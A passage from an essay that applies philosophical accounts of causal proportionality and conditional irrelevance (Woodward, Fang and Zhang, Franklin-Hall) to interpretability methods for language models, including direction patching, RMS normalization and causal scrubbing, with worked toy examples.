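We can check this in the small model, where the sum is exact. Patching the whole activation from (1, 1, 0) into (1, −1, 0) raises D by 4, from −1 to 3. The direction whose patch raises D the most is close to (0.23, 0.97, 0). Patching along it gives an activation of about (1.45, 0.89, 0) and a D of 3.24. This is 0.24 more than the whole-activation patch gives, because it raises h₁, although h₁ is 1 in both original activations. Patching the remaining perpendicular part as well would lower h₁ back to 1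 and reduce D by the same 0.24.

Methods that reward a large effect tend to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models and found that the usual version of DAS, applied just before the output, had a larger effect than patching the whole activation on almost all tasks. For a movie review in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the learned direction had three times the effect of switching the entire input. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of switching the input, most of the excess disappeared.

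They recommend comparing the effect of patching any learned direction with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. Even for the successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream, patching the direction removed 140.7 percent of the logit difference, while patching the whole activation removed 123.6 percent. The excess of about 17 percentage points doesn't make the direction a bad candidate, but it isn't evidence in its favor.

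The same comparison would be useful for the direction in pythia-1b's late head. Yao and colleagues reversed the model's verb preference by patching this direction. We would compare their result with the effect of patching all 256 numbers in the head's output to judge how much of the head's normal contribution the direction carries.

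## Finding the detail that can be left out

The last step in testing a candidate cause is to hold it fixed and change a detail that the explanation leaves out. If the effect never changes, that detail is conditionally irrelevant in Woodward's sense, and we can leave it out without losing anything. A method from machine learning instead starts with all the detail and identifies which distinctions to drop.

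### Conditional irrelevance

Detail Y is irrelevant to an effect conditional on a coarser variable X if both make a difference to the effect, but changing Y makes none once an intervention has fixed X. In the small model, the logit difference is D = h₁ + 2h₂. Let X be the weighted sum s = h₁ + 2h₂, and let Y be the pair of numbers h₁ and h₂. Changing either number alone changes D. But if we fix s at 3, we can replace the pair (1, 1) with (3, 0) or (−1, 2) and D stays at 3. The remaining number, h₃, doesn't count as conditionally irrelevant because it never affects D, and Woodward is interested in detail that affects the outcome, but only through the coarser variable.

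Philosophers often defend high-level explanations by appealing to multiple realizability, the fact that different physical states can realize the same high-level state. Conditional irrelevance is a much stronger condition, because all the states that realize a given value must also have the same effect. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, total cholesterol is multiply realizable, but the levels of HDL and LDL still matter once the total is fixed.

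Woodward's main example is a gas. A full description of its microscopic state needs six numbers for each molecule, three for position and three for momentum. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward puts the total at over 10²⁴. But a few macroscopic variables, such as temperature and volume, are enough to explain the pressure of the gas, because almost any rearrangement of the molecules that doesn't change those variables won't change the pressure either.

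Which details can be left out depends on the effect we want to explain. A gas's macroscopic variables don't account for its specific heat, which we need quantum mechanics to explain. In chemistry, the forces inside an atom's nucleus matter mostly through a few quantities, such as the nucleus's mass and charge, but an explanation of radioactive decay has to include those forces.

### When some detail still matters

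Complete irrelevance is rare. Even for the gas, some exceptional arrangements of molecules would behave differently, although their probability is zero. Woodward therefore allows weaker versions of the condition. The detail might be irrelevant for almost all of its values, or only within a range that includes the most likely ones. Or the coarse variable might account for most of the variation that the detail produces in the effect.

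Changing the small model's formula to D = h₁ + 2h₂ + 0.01h₃ illustrates the last version. If the three numbers vary independently and by the same amount, s still accounts for more than 99.99 percent of the variance in D. For a real network, a restricted range is often the natural choice, since we usually want to explain what happens with activations that real prompts produce. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, argues that the independence of higher-level sciences from physics also comes in degrees, and that philosophers are wrong to demand that it be all or nothing.

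Sometimes no usable coarse variable exists, a possibility the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff call "model chaos". If this were normal, engineers would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer. Woodward mentions a less extreme case, a model of major depression in men in which the causes include genetic risk, low self-esteem, substance abuse and the early loss of a parent. None of these makes the others irrelevant, so the explanation has to include all of them.

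Our need for a simple explanation doesn't guarantee that there is one. Woodward considers a high-level theory inadequate if it leaves out detail that matters to the effect, however convenient the theory is.

### Grouping states by their effects

The definition of conditional irrelevance lets us check a coarse variable we already have, but we also need a way to find one. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed a method for doing this with images. They wanted to know which feature of an image causes a person, animal or machine to respond in a certain way, when the raw data are only pixels.

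Their rule puts two images in the same group exactly when setting the image to one would give the response the same probability as setting it to the other. The cause variable then has one value for each group, so it leaves out any differences between images within a group.

The rule refers to setting the image rather than observing it, and the difference is important. In the main example, a hidden factor sometimes puts a vertical bar in the image and also makes the response more likely, independently of the bar. Another hidden factor sometimes adds a horizontal bar, and that bar itself makes the response more likely. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes the first hidden factor is present half the time.

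| Image contains | Probability of the response when we observe the image | Probability when we set the image ourselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.75 |

We need four groups of images to predict the response. But drawing a vertical bar on an image doesn't change the hidden factor, so it has no effect on the response. If we group images by how setting them affects the response, only two groups remain, and the cause variable is whether the image contains a horizontal bar.

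A direction in a language model is like the vertical bar if it predicts the verb but no later step uses it. Grouping activations by what they predict would then keep a distinction that doesn't affect the output.

Chalupka and colleagues also prove that the causal groups are almost always combinations of the predictive ones, as they are in the table. We therefore need far fewer experiments, because we can sort the states by what they predict, intervene to produce one state from each group, and merge the groups where the effect is the same. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the theorem to cases where the effect also needs grouping. The 2014 proofs assume a finite number of images and a response that either occurs or doesn't. Activations and logits vary continuously, but the grouping rule itself still makes sense for them.

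### The coarsest variable with a definite effect

The philosophers Fang and Zhang turn this rule into a definition of proportionality in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*. They say a variable has determinate effects on E if, for each of its values, every way of bringing about that value has the same effect on E. A cause variable is proportional if it has determinate effects on E and no coarser version of it does. They prefer coarser variables partly because claims about them entail the corresponding claims about finer ones.

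In the small model, the activations (1, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 5) differ in every coordinate but both give D = 3, so they belong in the same group when D is the effect. More generally, two activations belong together if and only if they have the same value of s. This makes s the coarsest variable with determinate effects on D.

If we only want to explain whether A or B ranks higher, we can use an even coarser variable, the sign of s, because A ranks higher whenever s is positive and B whenever s is negative. The table shows how the groups change with the effect we want to explain. The last column adds back the third token, C, whose logit is always 0.

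| Activation | s | D | Higher-ranked of A and B | Probabilities of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | A | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 |
| (−1, 2, 1) | 3 | 3 | A | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 |
| (3, 0, 5) | 3 | 3 | A | 0.953, 0.047, 0.000 |
| (0, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 | A | 0.506, 0.186, 0.307 |
| (1, −1, 0) | −1 | −1 | B | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 |

The first four activations can be grouped together when explaining the ranking, but only the first three when explaining D, and only the first two when explaining the full set of probabilities.

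Fang and Zhang's definition is stricter than Woodward's (P*). Woodward allows us to use s but doesn't object if we use h₁ and h₂ together with the formula for D. Under Fang and Zhang's definition, only s is proportional. The two definitions also disagree about the Shapiro–Sober function, Y = 6 + (X − 3)(22 − X), which we can rewrite as

Y = 96.25 − (X − 12.5)².

Values of X at the same distance from 12.5, such as 3 and 22, produce the same Y. The distance of X from 12.5 is therefore the coarsest variable with determinate effects, and X itself is too fine. Woodward sees nothing wrong with X as long as the explanation includes the function.

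In a deterministic system, the coarsest variable has exactly one value for each value of the effect, because any two states with the same result go into the same group. The coarsest variable for D is therefore always equivalent to D, and the useful information is in the formula for computing it from things we can set. The formula for s shows, for example, that raising h₁ by 2 has the same effect as raising h₂ by 1. The description "whatever makes D equal to 3" would pick out the same group of activations but explain nothing.

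### The final layer of a real model

The small model leaves out the rescaling step that most language models apply before computing logits. In many recent models, including Llama 3.1 8B, this step is root-mean-square (RMS) normalization. It divides every number in the final activation by a measure of the activation's overall size. If the activation is r and contains n numbers, that measure is

RMS(r) = √((r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) / n).

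The model also multiplies each number by a fixed weight gᵢ, called a gain, which it learned in training. (A tiny constant that prevents division by zero makes almost no difference here.) If uᵢ(w) is the i-th number in the unembedding column for token w, then the logit of w is

z(w) = Σ gᵢ rᵢ uᵢ(w) / RMS(r).

Subtracting the logit of "is" from the logit of "are" gives

z(are) − z(is) = s / RMS(r), where s = Σ gᵢ (uᵢ(are) − uᵢ(is)) rᵢ.

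The gains and the unembedding columns are the same for every prompt, so s is a weighted sum of the activation's entries with fixed weights, which measures the activation along a fixed direction. The logit difference depends only on s and the overall size of the activation. Llama's final activation has 4,096 numbers, so once we fix these two quantities, it can still vary in 4,094 dimensions without changing the logit difference.

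Suppose we add the rescaling step to the small model, with every gain equal to 1. At (1, 1, 0), s is 3 and the RMS is about 0.82, so D is about 3.67. At (3, 0, 5), s is also 3, but the RMS is about 3.37, so D is only about 0.89. The two activations therefore no longer belong in the same group. A better match for (1, 1, 0) is roughly (0.6, 1.2, 0.45), which has the same s and RMS.

The number h₃ was irrelevant to D before we added the rescaling, but now it is a cause. Raising it from 0 to 2 at (1, 1, 0) reduces D from 3.67 to 2.12, because it increases the activation's RMS. If we hold both s and the RMS fixed, changing h₃ makes no difference to D, so h₃ is now conditionally irrelevant. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied are similar, since they affect logits mainly by making the final activation larger. The RMS captures most of their effect on the logit difference, so we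 need not mention them separately when explaining it.

Keeping s and the RMS separate is more informative than replacing them with their ratio, because we can then tell whether an intervention changed the evidence for one verb over the other or only the scale. The ratio is the logit difference itself, which stays the same when we double every number in r, because both s and the RMS double.

Pythia-1b uses an older kind of rescaling that first subtracts the average of all 2,048 numbers. Two quantities are still enough, but this rescaling changes the weights in s, may add a constant to the result, and replaces the activation's overall size with the spread of its numbers around their average.

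### The whole distribution and the earlier layers

We can't leave out nearly as much if we want to explain the whole next-token distribution. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and the distribution fixes the logit difference between every pair of them. Each difference is a weighted sum of the numbers in the rescaled activation. If 4,096 of these sums are independent, they determine all 4,096 numbers. Two activations can then produce the same distribution only if one is a positive multiple of the other, so the only detail we can leave out is the activation's overall size, which is one number out of 4,096.

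In practice we might be able to leave out somewhat more detail if we also drop what is nearly irrelevant. The unembedding matrix maps some directions almost to zero, so changing an activation along one of them has little effect on the output distribution if we hold the activation's overall size fixed.

For earlier layers, a few numbers are not guaranteed to be enough, even for a single logit difference. The groups have such a simple description because the final step before the logits is a weighted sum with rescaling. Earlier activations pass through attention heads and neurons that combine them in more complicated ways. For example, an attention head multiplies what it reads from a position by how strongly it attends to that position.

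Suppose an earlier layer contains two numbers, a and b, and later steps multiply them, so that D = ab. The activations (1, 4) and (2, 2) belong in the same group because D is 4 for both. But no weighted sum of a and b, and so no single direction, gives the right groups. If we fix a + b at 4, for instance, D is 4 at (2, 2) but 3 at (1, 3), so the remaining detail still matters. Changing the weights doesn't help, because activations with the same D lie on a curve, while those with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line.

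Before the last layer, attention heads can still bring in information from earlier words, so the activation at "cabinet" doesn't determine the verb by itself. We have to include the activations at other positions or hold them fixed.

The grouping rule still defines a coarsest variable for any layer. We could compute it by running the rest of the network and recording the logit difference, but that description would be as complicated as the computation we wanted to simplify. Woodward's qualification about variables we can formulate or measure therefore matters. Researchers may find a direction at an earlier layer that accounts for most of a logit difference, but that is an empirical discovery about the particular model and prompts.

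### Swapping detail within a group

Outside the final layer, we need experiments to check whether detail is irrelevant. A natural approach is to replace an activation with one from another input in the same group. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a simple example. If a component only detects whether a number is even, swapping in its activation from a different even number should not change the output.

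Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) makes this systematic. A researcher first writes down a hypothesis that matches parts of the network with steps in a simple diagram. In the post's example, each input contains three numbers. The hypothesis is that one activation represents whether the first number is above 3, another represents whether the second number is above 3, and a third represents whether at least one of these is true.

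The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the hypothesis implies that we can swap the first activation between these inputs. We can't swap the second activation, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. We can swap the activation that combines the two results, because at least one of the first two numbers is above 3 in each input. If a part of the network is unimportant under the hypothesis, we can use its activation from any input.

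The algorithm works backward from the output and makes every replacement that the hypothesis permits, choosing the new inputs at random. It then measures how well the altered network performs. A score of 100 percent means that it does as well as the original network, and 0 percent means that it does only as well as the original would with the correct answers shuffled.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They hypothesized that two attention heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and that a third checks the nesting. When they also specified how the first two heads get their information, the network kept 88 percent of its performance. Specifying this for the third head instead gave 84 percent, and specifying it for all three gave 72 percent. A more detailed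 hypothesis permits more replacements, so there are more chances to disturb something that matters.

The method was more useful for improving an explanation of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. The researchers first proposed a simple account in which the relevant head looks for an earlier match to a single token, but this preserved only 35 percent of the performance. They then revised the account so that the head compares three consecutive tokens, and added several other routes for information, which raised the figure to 86 percent. The first account had grouped together contexts that the model treats differently.

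An explanation can score highly under causal scrubbing and still be wrong or incomplete. If two features always occur together in the data, they sort the inputs into the same groups, so causal scrubbing can't show which one the network uses. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also mentions this weakness, along with the method's heavy reliance on the initial hypothesis. Redwood Research describes cases in which errors offset each other. For example, a network may contain components that suppress a useful shortcut. If the explanation omits those components, scrubbing away their effect can improve performance and hide the omission.

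Causal scrubbing also can't show that a variable is coarse enough. Suppose a hypothesis puts every input in a group of its own. Replacements within a group would then change nothing, so the network would keep all of its performance. The test can show that we have left out too much detail, but we need a separate comparison to find out whether we could leave out more.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three related tests. The strictest, full causal abstraction, also involves moving between groups and checking that the output changes as the explanation predicts. This is the same as setting a candidate to different values to look for false dependence, so the two kinds of experiment complement each other. Causal scrubbing also becomes impractical for complicated hypotheses, according to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for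 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), because it treats each path through the network separately and the number of paths grows exponentially.

One of the method's creators later wrote, in a comment on the post, that its main contribution was negative, because it showed that popular explanations were less accurate than researchers had thought and helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. The creator also doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. Others replied that the method had confirmed explanations of several small models, including ones that do modular arithmetic. We should expect the low scores if complete conditional irrelevance is rare, and they don't rule out explanations that leave out a known, limited amount of detail.

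Causal scrubbing needs to be modified for directions, because it only allows swaps between inputs that agree exactly, and two sentences will almost never have exactly the same value along a direction. For the late head in pythia-1b, we could take the head's output from another sentence, adjust it along the subject-number direction until it matches the original value, and patch it in. This would change the other 255 dimensions of the output while keeping the value along that direction fixed. If the logit difference hardly changed over many such swaps, we could leave those dimensions out of the explanation. We should choose sentences whose values are already close, since a large adjustment might create an activation that no input produces.

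### Does proportionality favor merging every cause?

A preference for coarse variables can select one that is too coarse. Franklin-Hall's merged variable, which combines a red target, tickling and brain stimulation, matches pecking one-to-one. It also covers more situations than RED, which gives no information about tickling. A requirement based on both features will therefore favor the merged variable.

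Franklin-Hall thinks this result is absurd. Such explanations cause "explanatory hypoxia" because they are so general that we learn hardly anything from them about what produced the effect. In her more realistic example, ecologists might explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. The merged explanation would be that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the burrows.

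The grouping rule from causal feature learning has the same tendency. If we apply it to every combination of target color, tickling and stimulation, it groups together all the combinations that lead to pecking. Fang and Zhang avoid this by comparing only variables that describe the same thing at different levels of detail, so we have to decide what counts as the same thing before grouping.

Woodward's reply gives us a way to decide by distinguishing different variables from different values of one variable. A cannonball can't have a mass of 10 kg and 20 kg at the same time, so these are two values of a single variable. But a target can be red while someone tickles the pigeon, so color and tickling are separate variables. Woodward's general condition, which he calls independent fixability, is that we could set each variable to any of its values whatever values the others have. Franklin-Hall's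 own definition of distinct variables is very similar.

Keeping the variables separate preserves information. Three variables (red or not red, tickled or not, and stimulated or not) make eight combinations, while the merged variable has only two values. The separate variables can therefore represent the effect of a blindfold, which blocks the route from color to pecking but not the route from tickling to pecking.

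Franklin-Hall anticipated a reply of this kind. She argues that if we judge a whole network of causes by how much it covers, a network with scarlet/cyan in place of red/not red can cover just as much, so proportionality no longer gives a reason to prefer RED. But the scarlet/cyan network leaves out what happens when the target is maroon. We could add another variable for maroon, but nobody can make the same surface scarlet and maroon all over. Woodward's condition, which separates tickling from color, therefore makes these shades values of a single color variable.

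The other problem she raises is that once we allow networks of causes, the most detailed network will always be preferred, because it opens up every black box. Woodward accepts part of this. If neurobiological facts make a difference to behavior even when we hold the psychological ones fixed, he thinks an explanation should include both. But where the finer detail is conditionally irrelevant to the effect, adding it reveals no further dependence.

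### Is a direction a merged cause?

A direction in a language model combines many quantities that we can set separately, so it might seem to be the kind of variable that Woodward rejects. For example, the sum s in the small model combines h₁ and h₂, either of which can have any value regardless of the other. Interpretability researchers rarely address this problem directly. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) criticizes them for often leaving the basic causal units of their explanations undefined.

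Cutting the connection between h₁ and the logits would be a counterpart to the blindfold. D would then equal 2h₂, so it would be 2 at (1, 1, 0) and 0 at (3, 0, 5), although s is 3 at both. An explanation that uses only s can't represent this difference.

Woodward also has doubts about scattered variables in general, and suggests in a footnote that a good high-level variable should have a certain coherence. Placing a gas in a heat bath, for example, affects its molecules in a coordinated way. Other variables we could define are spread across a system and don't correspond to anything we could measure or manipulate as a unit. He admits that he can't state the coherence condition precisely. It is unclear whether his worry applies to a direction in thousands of dimensions, which looks scattered but which researchers can measure and set in one operation.

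Woodward regards temperature as a legitimate cause, even though it combines the motions of many molecules, each of which could move differently while the others stayed the same. So a variable isn't a bad merger just because we can set its components separately, which is a good reason not to reject directions too quickly.

Conditional irrelevance isn't a sufficient test either, because the merged pigeon variable passes it. Once we know that at least one of the causes of pecking is present, which one it is makes no difference to the pecking. The merged variable fails only when something interrupts one cause's route to the pecking and leaves another's intact. So whether we can leave out the components of a direction depends on whether they affect the output by separate routes, and whether we want the explanation to cover interventions that interrupt those routes.

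There is a good case that a direction in the residual stream isn't a merger. The stream has no privileged basis, so the individual numbers are no more natural than other weighted sums of them. The components that read from the stream also respond to weighted sums. If a later neuron reads the direction s, s is the quantity that affects the neuron, and h₁ and h₂ are just one way of describing s.

The case is weaker for a sum across neurons. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and each neuron has its own outgoing weights. Researchers also often ablate a single neuron. If we replaced pythia-1b's ten plural-sensitive neurons with their weighted sum, the explanation might predict the verb very well in the intact network but get it wrong after such an ablation. We can avoid this by listing the neurons as separate variables and stating the weight of each in the sum,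 as the formula D = h₁ + 2h₂ does for the small model.

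## Whether a coarser variable is better, and how much loss to accept

If we know the outputs and weights of pythia-1b's ten plural-sensitive neurons, we can compute their weighted sum, so the longer description contains everything in the shorter one. By the same reasoning, a list of every neuron's output, together with the function from those outputs to the logits, satisfies (P*) at least as well as any coarser description of the same neurons. But proportionality began with the intuition that "red" explains Sophie's pecking better than an exact shade does. Philosophers disagree about how much of that intuition to keep, and about whether we should ever choose a coarse variable that loses some information.

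### Permission without preference

*Proportionality in Causation, Part I* traces the problem to Woodward's decision to drop the ban on redundancy. Without the ban, the requirement doesn't seem to favor more general causes, because any cause sufficient for an effect, however specific, can appear in a fully accurate and exhaustive account.

This matters to philosophers who hoped to show that biology or psychology sometimes explains better than physics. In an example of Hilary Putnam's, a square peg doesn't fit into a round hole. We could explain this by the two shapes or by the exact physical arrangement of both objects. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that an equation linking every such arrangement to whether the peg fits would be accurate and exhaustive but hugely redundant. The shapes therefore give the better explanation only if redundancy is a fault, and otherwise the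 two explanations are equally good. Rubenstein concludes that Woodward has given up trying to show that the shapes explain better, and claims only that proportionality permits us to use them.

Hitchcock doesn't regret this, since the exact weight of his falling picture leaves nothing out once we add the rule about the hook. Woodward agrees, but he replies that someone who uses Hitchcock's format still has to decide whether to stop at the picture's weight or go on to describe the molecules in its frame. He answers that more detail isn't wrong, but the explanation needs only the variables that fully specify what the effect depends on.

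The permission to stop at a coarse variable is useful because it applies only if the remaining detail is conditionally irrelevant to the effect. Total cholesterol fails that test for heart disease. We can therefore use (P*) to judge when it is safe to leave detail out, even if it never requires us to do so.

### Explanations that exist only in principle

Some philosophers argue that detailed explanations are better than coarse ones. In 2003 Woodward and Hitchcock proposed that an explanation is deeper the more questions it answers about what would have happened if conditions had been different. Franklin-Hall compares two explanations of why a car speeds up. One cites only that the driver pressed the gas pedal, while the other also describes the parts of the engine and how they affect each other. The second answers every question the first does, as well as what would happen if the pedal stopped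 controlling the engine.

If we repeat the comparison at lower and lower levels, we end up at fundamental physics. The philosopher Brad Weslake uses "Fundamentalism" for the view that, human limitations aside, higher-level explanations are never better than those of physics. He argues that interventionism implies this view, and he counts that against interventionism.

Woodward replies that an explanation must display the dependence it claims. Even if the behavior of the stock market follows in principle from the standard model of particle physics, pointing this out doesn't tell anyone what stock prices depend on, and no serious researcher would stop there. He compares such a claim to saying that a proof exists without producing it. Since nobody knows the exact physical state of an economy, high-level explanations best satisfy (P*) in practice.

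This reply is weaker for a neural network, because the detailed description is available. Anyone can download the weights of pythia-1b, and a computer can record every activation as the model processes "The keys to the cabinet". The run takes roughly ten billion additions and multiplications, and we could print them all. Woodward says that a typical way to display a dependence in physics is a calculation that connects the explanatory premises to the outcome, even if no human can follow it. By that standard, the printout arguably displays how the logits follow from the weights and the input.

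A single run covers only one state of the network. To find out what would have happened if a neuron's output had been different, we have to change that output and run the rest of the network again. We can test any particular change this way, but we can test every combination of changes only when there are few variables. If we treat neurons as on/off switches, the 18 that Yao and colleagues identified have about 262,000 combinations, which is a manageable number of runs. The 8,192 neurons of one layer, at one word, have about 10²⁴⁶⁶ combinations, too many for any table to list the results.

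There is a good case that a machine can answer any question on request without displaying the pattern behind its answers, although Woodward deliberately gives no complete account of what displaying involves. A calculator that returned the correct D for any activation of the small model would not show that h₃ is irrelevant, which is obvious from the formula D = h₁ + 2h₂.

At the final layer, however, the detailed explanation meets the requirement under any interpretation. We can easily write a formula for the logit difference in terms of all 2,048 numbers, and see from it how changing each number would change the result. Woodward's reply therefore gives us no reason to prefer a coarser variable there, and any such reason would have to come from elsewhere.

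### What a coarse claim implies

One argument for coarser variables is that claims about them imply more. We can call X a determinate cause of Y if each value of X has the same effect on Y however we set it, and at least two values have different effects. A refinement of X is a variable whose values are more specific versions of X's values, with at least one for each value of X. For example, scarlet/cyan is a refinement of red/not red. It follows from these definitions that if X is a determinate cause of Y, so is every refinement of X.

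Any way of making the target scarlet is also a way of making it red, so if every way of making it red has the same effect, every way of making it scarlet has that effect too. The same reasoning applies to cyan, since any way of making the target cyan is a way of making it not red. The first condition therefore carries over to the refinement. The second does too, because scarlet has the same effect as red, cyan has the same effect as not red, and these two effects differ.

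In the small model, the pair (h₁, h₂) is a refinement of the weighted sum s = h₁ + 2h₂, and both are determinate causes of D. If s is a determinate cause, the pair must be too, but we can't infer the claim about s from the claim about the pair. If D were h₁ times h₂, for example, the pair would still be a determinate cause, but fixing s would not fix D.

This is a good reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet or cyan" in ordinary sentences of the form "C caused E". The reason is weaker once we state the function. If we know that D = h₁ + 2h₂, we can deduce that D depends only on s, so the detailed explanation implies the coarse one. The theorem is a reason to prefer coarse variables only when we name a cause without stating how the effect depends on it.

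Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends a moderate preference for abstraction on related grounds. For an interventionist, explaining an event aims to identify interventions that would have changed it. Suppose Suzy breaks a window by throwing a rock at 3.8 meters per second, and any speed above 3 would have broken it. An explanation that contrasts 3.8 with 2 meters per second identifies one change that would have saved the window. One that contrasts speeds above 3 with all lower speeds includes that change and many more, so it is strictly more informative.

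Blanchard gives credit for wider coverage only when it extends to other values of the same thing, such as other speeds of the rock. The argument therefore doesn't lead to the merged causes that troubled Franklin-Hall, because merging different causes loses information. Suppose we say that the window broke because the rock was faster than 3 meters per second or a bomb exploded nearby. This covers more situations, but it no longer tells us that slowing the rock would have been enough to save the window, since it leaves open whether there was a bomb. It also suggests that preventing an explosion might have helped, when there wasn't one.

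Blanchard's argument doesn't give a reason to prefer "above 3" to a variable with a separate value for every speed. Blanchard relies on the ban on redundancy to justify that preference. In a footnote, Blanchard doubts that the Shapiro–Sober example should have led Woodward to stop preferring red to a many-valued color variable, but doesn't develop the point.

### The cost of detail

Perhaps we prefer coarse explanations because they are easier to give and understand. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) base a theory on considerations like these in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They model explanation as a conversation in which a listener asks why something happened and then has to act on the answer. If Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, "I was just in Rome" is a good answer unless he already knows that it rained there all week.

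In the model, the listener begins with probabilities for the ways the world might be. A message of the form "because X" rules out every possibility in which X isn't a cause of the outcome, and the listener then chooses the action that looks best. The speaker, who knows the truth, anticipates this and picks a message m with probability proportional to

exp(β · [U(m) − Cost(m)]).

Here U(m) is the reward the listener can expect after hearing m, Cost(m) is the effort of producing and processing m, and β measures how reliably the speaker picks the best option. The goodness of an explanation is how much it raises the listener's expected reward compared with hearing nothing.

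Harding and colleagues list the right level of abstraction among the virtues their theory should account for. Applying the model to Hitchcock's picture example, with invented figures, shows how its cost term might contribute. Suppose a friend wants to know whether the same hook would hold a 25-pound mirror, and the right decision is worth 10 points. The model subtracts 1 point for the message "It weighed more than the 20 pounds the hook can hold" and 3 points for a message giving the exact weight and a table of what happens at every weight. Both messages lead to the right decision, so their net values are 9 and 7. If β is 1, the speaker is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to choose the short message.

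The short message is preferable only because it is shorter. The measure of goodness doesn't penalize length, so it rates the two explanations equally. If the friend had to pay for shipping the picture, the exact weight would be worth a longer message. The model can therefore explain why people often prefer coarse explanations, but it doesn't show that coarse explanations contain more information.

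### Why the finer cause is never less informative

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, argue that coarse explanations can't contain more information than finer ones. They use two measures from information theory. The first, which they take to capture Woodward's 2010 definition of proportionality, is highest when the values of cause and effect match one-to-one. The second, specificity, is the share of our uncertainty about the effect that learning the cause's value removes.

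In one example, a low-level cause has four equally likely states, a high-level cause groups them into two pairs, and the effect either happens or doesn't.

| Low-level state | Probability of the effect | High-level value | Probability of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | First | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.8 | First | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.2 | Second | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | Second | 0.2 |

The high-level cause is slightly more proportional than the low-level cause, scoring 0.085 against 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it is less specific, at 0.158 against 0.195, because grouping states 1 and 2 hides the difference between a probability of 0.5 and one of 0.8. Grouping only states 3 and 4 would give a three-valued variable that keeps the full specificity of 0.195.

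The high-level cause can never have greater specificity than the low-level cause, because knowing the low-level state already tells us the high-level value. The two are equally specific when the remaining low-level detail is conditionally irrelevant. Gebharter and Eronen therefore accept Woodward's claim that higher-level explanations can be just as good as lower-level ones, but they argue that this claim rests entirely on specificity. In their view, (P*) without the ban on redundancy is no longer a version of proportionality.

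This result is consistent with the theorem about determinate causes, because the two compare different things. The theorem compares bare causal claims, and shows that the coarse claim implies more about how other variables would behave. Gebharter and Eronen assume that we already know how probable the effect is for each state of the cause, and ask how much we then learn from the cause's value. If we already know how Sophie responds to every shade, we can't learn more from "red" than from "scarlet", but if we know nothing about her, we learn more from "red made her peck" than from "scarlet made her peck".

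For a language model, we can usually measure the function instead of guessing it, so Gebharter and Eronen's comparison is more relevant. They also expect exact ties to be rare in complicated systems. If a mental state leads to another with probability 0.7 when one brain state realizes it and 0.69 when another does, the finer description is more informative. Neural networks probably contain many differences of this size, so we will often have to choose between a simple variable and a slightly more informative one.

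### One cause with several effects

Another reason to keep the detail is that one cause may have several effects. Hitchcock prefers the picture's exact weight to the two-valued variable "over 20 pounds or not" because he also wants to know what it will cost to ship the picture, whether he can lift it, and whether a 40-pound hook would hold it. The two-valued variable is useful for predicting whether one particular hook will hold the picture, but for little else. Hitchcock credits a similar point to a 2014 paper by Hoffmann-Kolss.

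The first hook fails above 20 pounds and the second above 40. Woodward, discussing the same case, imagines being unable to lift more than 50. A shared variable that covers all three effects needs four values: up to 20 pounds, from 20 to 40, from 40 to 50, and above 50. Each new threshold adds another value, and if the shipping cost depends on every pound, we might as well use the weight itself.

The same thing happens when one feature of a language model influences many outputs. Neuron 2069 in Gemma 2B, for example, promotes either plural or singular verb forms, depending on the sign of its output. Suppose the rest of the network raises the scores of some singular forms more than others, so that "are" outscores "is" when the neuron's output is above 1, but "have" outscores "has" only when it is above 3 (these figures are invented). A two-valued variable can explain either ranking but not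 both. With a hundred verbs we might need a hundred such variables, and it would be simpler to use the neuron's output and state a threshold for each verb.

Woodward agrees that explaining several effects can push us toward finer variables, but he doesn't think this undermines proportionality. In some sciences, one level of detail works for a whole family of effects. For example, temperature, pressure and volume can all be explained by other variables of the same kind. He suggests we should probably apply proportionality to groups of variables instead of single pairs of cause and effect.

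The weights determine whether a language model's verbs form such a family. In the small model, s = h₁ + 2h₂ fully explains D. Suppose the model has a second pair of tokens whose logit difference is 3h₁ + 6h₂, which equals 3s. Then s explains both differences. If the second difference were 2h₁ + h₂ instead, s would explain only the first. For example, s is 3 at both (1, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0), but the second difference is 3 at the first point and 6 at the second. We would need both h₁ and h₂ to explain the two differences.

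To test a direction in pythia-1b, we could hold its value fixed, vary the rest of the activation, and record the logit differences for several pairs of verbs at once. If the logit difference stays nearly constant for "are" and "is" but not for "were" and "was", the direction explains agreement for the first pair but not the second, and we shouldn't describe it as the model's representation of grammatical number in general.

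### Accepting some loss

So far, leaving out detail has been acceptable only when it doesn't matter to the effect. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo argue that we should sometimes leave out detail that does matter. They call this lossy compression, a computing term for making a file smaller by discarding some of its information.

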